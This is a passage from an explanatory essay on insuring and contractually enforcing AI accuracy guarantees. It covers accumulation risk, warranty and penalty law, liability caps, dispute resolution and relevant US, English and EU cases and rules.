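| Offer | What triggers payment | Who decides | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's refund | Customer is dissatisfied within 90 days | Customer | Fin fees, up to $1 million |
| Fin's 65% promise | Resolution rate below 65% | Presumably Fin's own count | $1 million |
| Mosaic's cover with Munich Re | AI misses an agreed accuracy target | Data on real outcomes | What the supplier owes its customers, up to €15 million |
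| Armilla | Accuracy falls below initial expectations | Insurer | Compensation for the decline |
| Cowbell, as Bacudo describes it | An "AI Incident" | Business reports a loss, insurer assesses it | Some of its own losses and claims by others |

These products cover risks that ordinary insurance is starting to exclude. Bauer (2026) notes in *Insuring the Fallback* that US general liability forms began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, just as specialist policies with limits in the tens of millions appeared. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes the same trend. A company can therefore lose cover it thought it had, even if it buys no new AI system.

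Even a policy without an exclusion may not pay. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made during the policy period, and some also exclude conduct before a certain date. If a model deteriorates slowly over 18 months, the parties can dispute when the problem began. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), a lawyer for policyholders warns that insurers now ask applicants how they test and supervise their AI, and can use an inaccurate answer to deny a claim. A supplier that writes "a person reviews every output" on the form could have a claim denied if nobody does.

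No underwriter of AI performance appears to have published the customer's name or the amount for any claim it has paid. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the product has claims experience, and Berger's remarks about causes imply that Munich Re has seen losses. Without more detail, a buyer can't tell how often these policies or Fin's million-dollar guarantee pay out, how long payment takes or what the insurer or vendor disputes.

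### When every customer claims in the same week

Insurers pool risks, and a home insurer can predict its yearly losses because one kitchen fire doesn't cause another. But AI customers often share a model, and PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) warns that one failure could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

Suppose an underwriter sells the $100,000 cover described earlier to 1,000 buyers, each with a 2% chance of a bad month. Assume for simplicity that everyone learns the true error rates. In one case, the failures are independent, perhaps because each buyer has its own model. In the other, all 1,000 use the same model, and a faulty update affects them all at once.

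| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per month | $2 million | $2 million |
| Months with no claims | Practically none | 98% |
| Claims in a bad month | About $3 million | $100 million |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 99% of months | $3.1 million | $100 million |

The average loss is the same in both cases, so a premium of $2,000 a month per buyer looks fair in both. With a shared model, though, the underwriter needs 32 times as much in reserve, which takes 50 months of premiums to build up. The chance of a shared failure within the first year is about 21%.

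Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but even a weak link does a lot of harm. For n buyers whose losses each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Here σ is $14,000. With 1,000 independent buyers, the result is about $440 per buyer. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to about $3,200, and adding more buyers cannot reduce this risk below $3,100.

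An underwriter can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any one event. If a shared failure costs 1,000 buyers $100,000 each, an underwriter with a $10 million limit survives, but each buyer receives only $10,000. The underwriter can also spread its business across models from different developers, pass some of the risk to reinsurers, or exclude shared failures. A white paper by Privcore concludes that numerous, large and highly correlated harms from generative AI may not meet the usual criteria for insurability. Buyers should look for an event limit and ask how many other customers share it.

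### When a guarantee counts as insurance

A supplier that promises to pay for its customers' losses may need an insurance licence in the United States. The rules vary by state, and courts have said little about AI. Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, explain that a guarantee may escape regulation if it is incidental to another legitimate business. Courts in several states consider a contract's "principal object and purpose". It also matters whether the supplier controls the risk it covers.

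A supplier that promises a 2% error rate, includes the promise in its price and forfeits part of its fee if it misses that rate looks like a seller standing behind its own service. If it charges separately to reimburse claims handlers' mistakes, even when unusually difficult files caused them, it looks more like an insurer. A third party that guarantees somebody else's model has the weakest case for not being treated as an insurer, because it controls neither the model nor the service. It can avoid the problem by having a licensed insurer issue the cover, as Mosaic does for guarantees that AI suppliers give.

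Selarnick and Hoffnagle advise suppliers to keep payouts close to the price of the service, exclude events outside their control, charge no separate fee for the guarantee and avoid marketing it as a major new offering. This is sensible legal advice, but it works against the buyer. Small payouts are a weak signal of quality, and including the guarantee in a single price makes customers whose errors cost little pay for those whose errors cost a lot. Excluding outside events also reopens the dispute about whether the files or the model caused the errors. A stake of $26,600 on a $50,000 bill fits the advice fairly well, but full compensation of $120,000 fits it badly, so a supplier that wants to offer that much should probably have an insurer provide it.

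### Can underwriters do the verifying?

An underwriter loses money if it misjudges an AI model, so it has more reason to measure carefully than a firm that only sells certificates. Munich Re's *Case Study Fraugster* presents the reinsurer as such an underwriter, evaluating fraud-prevention software that users find hard to assess.

But an underwriter can profit without knowing which suppliers are reliable, whereas the buyer of the summaries needs to know whether its own supplier is. If the underwriter expects ten of its 100 suppliers to switch to cheaper models, it can charge all 100 a little more and never find out which ten switched.

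Bauer's model makes the difference precise, for professional firms that pledge to pay for AI errors their staff fail to catch. The range of client contracts over which a pledge can separate good firms from bad ones depends on

own capital + (1 + loading) × audit precision × underwriter's capacity

where the loading is the underwriter's mark-up and the audit precision is the chance that its audit reveals how good the firm is. Let a firm have $1 million of its own and $10 million of cover at a 20% mark-up. If the underwriter never audits, the total is $1 million, as if the cover didn't exist. If its audits reveal the truth half the time, the total is $7 million. This is theory rather than evidence about real policies, but it gives buyers a good question to ask about an "insured" AI product: what did the underwriter test, and on whose files?

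An underwriter gains from finding a supplier's errors before it sells a policy, because it can charge more, but after a claim it gains from finding fewer, because it pays out less. Its premium is therefore better evidence of the supplier's reliability than its decision on a claim, provided it tested the supplier individually and the buyer can see the price.

Insurance can also undo the payment rule it is meant to support. If an underwriter reimburses 80% of the supplier's $26,600 stake, the supplier risks only $5,320 of its own money. Switching to the cheaper model then costs the supplier an average of about $4,000 a month in forfeited stakes but saves it $20,000. The supplier should therefore bear the whole stake as the deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays). The underwriter can cover the much larger losses from a bad update above that amount, but should refuse to pay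 for a deliberate switch. It can prove such a switch only if the contract requires a signed record of which model produced each summary.

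## Proving a breach and enforcing the promise

Suppose the supplier promises in the insurer's order form that at most 2% of summaries will contain errors, and in March the verifier finds ten errors in a sample of 190. Those checks cost $1,900 and are probably enough to prove a breach. Proving how much money the bad summaries cost the insurer could take nearly $2 million of checks. If the contract fixes the payment in advance, the insurer doesn't have to prove its loss, and courts in the United States and England would probably enforce a fixed payment of about the $26,600 calculated earlier. Otherwise the insurer has to prove its loss and then overcome the supplier's exclusions and liability cap.

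### From sales talk to a binding term

American sellers can give a warranty without using the word. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law on commercial transactions that the states have adopted with variations. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014), a promise or statement of fact about the goods is a warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, but opinion and praise are not. "At most 2% of summaries will contain an error listed in Schedule A" is a promise, while "industry-leading accuracy" is praise. "About 98% accurate" falls between the two because a court would first have to decide what "accurate" means.

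A sample can also create a warranty that the rest of the goods will match it. An insurer that tested 400 summaries before signing might argue that the trial was such a sample. The supplier could reply that nobody expects 100,000 different summaries to match 400 earlier ones, so writing the trial's error rate into the contract would be safer.

These UCC rules apply to goods and, according to FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements*, to most commercial software licences. A model that customers access over the internet looks more like a service, so a court might apply general contract law and use the UCC only as a guide, but a clear written promise is binding under either.

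The supplier's next defence is that its standard terms disclaim all warranties of accuracy. Under the UCC, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316*, a court should read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and otherwise ignore the disclaimer. "At most 2%" is hard to reconcile with "no warranty of accuracy", so the promise should still bind the supplier. In a case described in LexisNexis' *Drafting Landmines*, the court held the food company SunOpta to a detailed description of its sunflower kernels, even though SunOpta had also supplied a general statement that no warranty was implied.

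That protection is much weaker for promises made outside the contract, because courts usually refuse to consider an earlier sales presentation that contradicts a complete written agreement. This is another reason to put the 2% figure in the order form.

### Ten errors in 190

In a civil case, the insurer has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. This is a lower standard than the 95% confidence that statisticians often use, but whether the insurer can meet it depends partly on how likely a breach seemed before anyone looked at the sample. The table assumes that the supplier used the same model for every summary, either the promised one or the cheaper one.

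| Errors in 190 summaries | Chance of a switch, if 50% likely beforehand | Chance of a switch, if 10% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44% | 8% |
| 7 | 67% | 19% |
| 8 | 84% | 37% |
| 9 | 93% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |

Ten errors are enough whether or not the judge already had reason to suspect the supplier. Seven are enough only if the judge did, for example because the summaries suddenly began arriving faster. Judges don't normally make this calculation, but the two sides' experts would probably argue about some version of it.

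The parties can avoid the argument by making the sample result the test. The supplier promises that the verifier will find no more than six errors in each month's 190 summaries, weighted to the agreed mix of files, rather than promising a true error rate that nobody can observe. A seventh error is then a breach even if the supplier was unlucky, so the price has to cover that risk.

### Which losses did the breach cause?

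Proving that the supplier served the cheaper model all month does not show which errors the switch caused, because the promised model would also have made some. Suppose the promised model would have made 2,000 errors, and the cheaper one made the same 2,000 plus 3,000 more. Any given error then has a 60% chance of being one of the extra ones, so on the balance of probabilities the breach caused it. The same reasoning applies to all 5,000 errors, so at $40 an error the insurer could in principle recover $200,000, even though the switch caused only $120,000 of its losses.

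If the error rate had risen only to 3.5%, the chance would be 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%, and every individual claim would fail, even though the insurer had certainly lost about $60,000. In general,

share of errors due to the breach = (actual rate − promised rate) / actual rate

and this exceeds one half only when the actual rate is more than double the promised one. Some courts have used a similar doubling test in cases about drugs and industrial diseases, where statistics show that a product harms people but not which people it harmed. Claiming the total loss from the extra errors avoids this all-or-nothing result.

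The total is still expensive to prove. Suppose the average loss is $40 per error because one error in 100 leads to a wrong payment that costs $4,000 and the rest do no harm. At a 5% error rate, only one summary in 2,000 contains such an error, so there is a 91% chance that a sample of 190 contains none. The sample could prove the breach beyond serious doubt without including any error that cost the insurer money. To estimate the loss to within about 20%, the insurer would need to find roughly 96 of the costly errors, which would mean checking 192,000 summaries for $1.92 million. Yet using the cheaper model for two months cost the insurer only $240,000 more than the promised model would have.

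Courts usually require less certainty about the size of a loss than about whether there was one, so a judge might accept a rougher estimate of the amount. The insurer could concentrate its checks on large payments or use its own claims history to show what an error typically costs. The supplier would then dispute the average cost and might argue that a competent claims handler would have noticed the mistakes.

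The insurer should promise only the checks it will actually make. Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that arise because the customer skipped an agreed human review. If the insurer has promised to review every summary, which it cannot afford to do, this exclusion would defeat most of its claim.

Courts also refuse compensation for losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided. Once the March result arrives, the insurer can't keep using the summaries as before and expect to recover all its losses. Checking every summary would cost too much, but the insurer could run the AI grader described earlier, which would flag about 6,850 summaries a month at a 5% error rate. Having experts read those would cost $68,500 and catch errors worth about $160,000. A judge might well ask why the insurer hadn't done this from April onwards.

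### Is the stake a penalty?

If the contract fixes the sum owed for a breach, the insurer doesn't have to trace losses to particular errors. Lawyers call such a sum liquidated damages if it is enforceable and a penalty if it is not. Under the UCC, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (2014), the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy otherwise, and an unreasonably large sum is void.

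The insurer has a strong case on difficulty of proof. The $26,600 stake also looks moderate, at less than a quarter of the monthly loss from a full switch. But the supplier can object that an honest supplier sometimes fails the test too, and then the insurer has lost nothing extra. It is fairer to compare the stake with the average extra loss in a month when the supplier fails the test. If the parties thought at signing that there was a 5% chance of a switch in any month, a failed test would raise that chance to about 33%, and the average extra loss would be about $40,000. The stake stays below the average loss as long as they put the initial chance at 3% or more. The contract should record this reasoning, because a judge may see the clause years later.

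England has had a more generous test since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court decided Cavendish v Makdessi and ParkingEye v Beavis. A sum payable on breach is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party, and that interest can go beyond compensation. In ParkingEye, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay cost the operator no money directly. The operator had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave so that others could park. The insurer similarly wants the supplier to keep its promise because it cannot check every summary.

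Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) quotes the court's strong initial presumption that properly advised parties of comparable bargaining power are the best judges of such a clause. A large AI supplier would find it hard to claim that an insurer had pressured it into accepting a $26,600 stake.

A larger stake is less certain to be enforced. If the insurer inspected only one month in ten, deterring a switch would require a stake of $266,000, more than twice the loss in the month inspected. In England, the insurer could argue that the sum also protects the nine months it doesn't inspect. An American court would be more likely to compare the sum with the harm from the particular breach before it.

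A single amount is also easier to challenge if the supplier owes as much for seven errors as for 15. The parties could instead agree on $6,000 for each error above six, up to the $50,000 monthly bill. This would cost an honest supplier about $900 a month on average, and one that had switched completely to the cheaper model about $21,300. The difference of $20,400 just exceeds the $20,000 saved by switching. But this scale does little to deter partial switches. Sending one file in ten to the cheaper model saves the supplier $2,000 and adds only about $770 to its expected payments.

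The parties could instead write the stake into the price, with a basic monthly fee of $23,400 and another $26,600 if the sample passes. The English penalty rule applies only to the consequences of a breach, so it does not cover a genuine performance payment. But judges look at what a clause does as well as what it is called, so the drafting has to be consistent. If the contract also promises that every sample will pass, withholding the $26,600 looks like damages for a breach.

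A fixed sum limits the insurer too. It normally replaces ordinary damages for the same breach, so the insurer could not collect $26,600 and then sue for $120,000. Some American courts distrust clauses that let the buyer choose whichever is larger. The insurer would do better to get two separate promises. The first would cover the sample and carry a fixed sum. In the second, the supplier would promise to use the named model and would owe ordinary damages if it secretly used another.

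### Getting past an exclusion or a cap

If the insurer sues for ordinary damages, the standard terms may limit what it can recover, and American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. The UCC section *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, as published by the New York State Senate, lets a seller exclude consequential (indirect) damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable. It treats exclusions of purely commercial losses much more leniently than exclusions that cover injuries to consumers.

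The same provision contains an exception that suits AI output unusually well. If the contract gives the buyer only one remedy and that remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer can use the ordinary remedies instead. Suppose the supplier's only obligation is to redo wrong summaries. The insurer has found ten of them but cannot ask for the other 4,990 or so to be redone because it cannot identify them. It could argue that the remedy has no value when nobody knows which summaries to redo. The supplier might respond by rerunning the whole month on the promised model for $30,000, which would fix most of the errors but would not recover money the insurer had already paid out.

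Even if the remedy fails, the separate exclusion of consequential damages may survive. FindLaw calls the law on this unsettled. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes notes that whether a remedy has failed is a question of fact, and that Kansas courts had not decided what then happens to the exclusion. Masuda Funai's *Are Remedies Limitations Enforceable When a Limited Remedy Fails* discusses Sanchelima v Walker Stainless, a 2019 case under Wisconsin law in which a federal appeals court upheld an award of lost profits despite the exclusion. Whether the insurer recovers its $120,000 a month could therefore depend on which state's law is chosen in the contract.

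#### Reasonableness in England

English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's written standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In St Albans v ICL, the computer company ICL supplied a local council with software that overstated the number of people liable for a local tax by nearly 3,000. The council therefore set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million, but ICL's terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed about the cap but reduced the damages because the council could collect some of the lost tax the following year.

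This is a close precedent for an AI error because the software produced a plausible figure that the customer relied on. But only one number was wrong, and everyone could trace the loss to it.

Watford Electronics v Sanderson had the opposite outcome in 2001. Watford, a mail-order company, claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system. The contract excluded indirect losses and limited other claims to the price paid, about £104,600. The Court of Appeal upheld both terms because experienced businesses with roughly equal bargaining power had negotiated the deal and could judge for themselves whether it was fair.

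The insurer's position is worryingly similar to Watford's. Its $600,000 cap would cover 42% of a year's losses, compared with about 8% in St Albans and 2% in Watford. Negotiating a promised error rate would also show that it could bargain over the terms. It should therefore ask for a higher cap on the accuracy promise in the same negotiation, rather than count on a judge to remove the cap later. The Act also gives no such protection where English law governs an otherwise foreign contract only because the parties chose it.

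#### Gross negligence

Many American states will not enforce a liability cap if the supplier was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in an ordinary mistake. Delta Air Lines is making this argument against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its lawsuit. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the fault.

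At that stage, the judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to reject the claim or limit damages to a few million dollars, 2LT International News reports. The US government has since closed a separate investigation into Delta's flight disruption (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*), but that did not settle the lawsuit, which appears not to have reached a verdict yet.

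The argument would be harder to make about an AI model, because a single test summary would almost certainly have looked fine, whereas a single test computer would have crashed. A supplier would need around 190 expert checks to have a good chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%. If the contract requires those checks before every update and the supplier skips them, the insurer has a much better case for gross negligence. Secretly billing for a model the supplier didn't run is worse than carelessness, and in England a company cannot cap its liability for its own fraud.

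### A refund without a judgment

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a supplier broke a promise about an AI model's error rate, though a tribunal may have done so in arbitration, which is usually private. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court relied partly on warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. The ruling suggests that such warnings will also help suppliers in contract disputes argue that the customer should have checked the output.

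Deloitte's refund to the Australian government shows how a dispute can end without going to court. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 for a 237-page review of a computer system that automated welfare penalties. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, exposed the errors after reading the published version (Associated Press, 2025). He noticed that it credited a colleague with a book on a subject outside her field, and went on to find up to 20 errors.

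Deloitte repaid the final instalment, just over A$97,000 according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract price. In the revised report, it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, but it did not say whether AI had caused the errors. One senator called for a full refund, but the department said that the report's substance was intact and its recommendations had not changed, which would have made it hard to claim much more in court.

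The department was the buyer, but an outsider with the right expertise found the errors, and only because the department had published the report. Nobody outside the insurer will see its claim files. Rudge could also prove these errors easily, by checking whether a book existed. An omitted back injury would have been much harder to spot.

### Rules that a contract cannot waive

A supplier can disclaim accuracy in its contract and still break the law by exaggerating it in advertising. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was 98% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), tests put its accuracy at about 53% on non-academic AI-generated text. The model behind the tool had been tuned on academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing material, so the advertised accuracy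 was for the wrong kind of text.

The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claim about effectiveness, keep that evidence and tell eligible customers about the settlement. Like the Pieces settlement, the order mainly affects future advertising. Its listed terms include no refunds, and private buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act. However, the evidence a company must keep could help a buyer who sues for breach of contract.

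The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Under *Article 15*, the instructions for these systems must declare their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. A declared figure would give a buyer something definite to rely on if the test resembled the buyer's own work.

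The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The insurer's claim summaries probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, because the listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

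The AI Act may help companies that build high-risk products on another company's model. The builder and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. The 2026 changes added fines for breaking this rule. The rule doesn't oblige the supplier to promise an error rate, but a builder that must declare its product's accuracy has a good reason to ask for one.

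As corrected in May 2026, the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability toward the injured person.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The insurer could not recover any of its $120,000. A patient injured because an AI summary omitted an allergy might have a claim against the software's manufacturer, even if a doctor also made a mistake. The patient would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong summary might not prove that.

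Under the directive, if a manufacturer fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same reasoning supports a term in a business contract that counts a sampled summary as an error when the supplier cannot prove which model wrote it. Without such a term, a supplier might do better by losing its logs than by showing them to the verifier.

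### Judges, arbitrators and experts

In Bauer's model of liability pledges, a client with proof of a failure pursues payment only if the pledge covers the cost of doing so. If the insurer is owed $26,600 for each failed month and suing costs $100,000, it would need four failed months before suing was worthwhile. The insurer can improve its position by withholding the money when a sample fails, so that the supplier has to decide whether a claim is worth the expense. It would be fairer to both if a third party held the money and released it according to the verifier's result.

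The parties also need a cheaper way to settle disagreements about individual summaries. In expert determination, they agree to be bound by a specialist's answer to a defined question. In arbitration, one or more private judges decide the whole dispute after hearing evidence and legal argument.

| | Court | Arbitration | Expert determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Judge, or sometimes a jury | Arbitrators the parties choose | Specialist the parties choose |
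| Privacy | Usually public | Usually private | Private |
| Getting the supplier's records | Strong powers to order disclosure | Can order the parties to disclose | Depends on the contract |
| Chance to appeal | Widest | Narrow | Narrow |
| Enforcement abroad | Varies by country | A treaty covers more than 170 countries | Usually needs a new claim for the debt |
| Best question for it | Does the law void the cap? | Did the supplier secretly switch models? | Is this summary wrong? |

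Suppose the verifier counts seven errors and the supplier disputes two. An expert in claims handling can read both files in an hour or so and apply the agreed definition. If the expert accepts either objection, the count falls to six or fewer and the supplier keeps its $26,600. The expert should see the two disputed summaries among several others, without knowing that the result depends on them. A judge would need other experts to explain the same files, which would cost far more than the sum in dispute.

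The expert's instructions matter because the right of appeal is narrow. In England, a court will generally enforce the decision even if the expert made a mistake, unless there was fraud or the expert answered a different question from the one in the contract. Many contracts add an exception for obvious errors. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and a court may treat a vaguely worded clause as an arbitration agreement. The clause should say that the expert is not an arbitrator and decides only whether the disputed summaries contain listed errors.

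An expert in claims handling shouldn't decide whether the supplier acted deliberately or whether the cap applies, because those questions need witnesses, internal records and legal argument. Arbitration is usually a better choice for them than court because the hearing is private, which protects the claimants' medical histories and the supplier's technical secrets. But that privacy also keeps the next buyer from learning anything from the result. If the insurer wants a public ruling that a promised AI error rate is enforceable, it must go to court.
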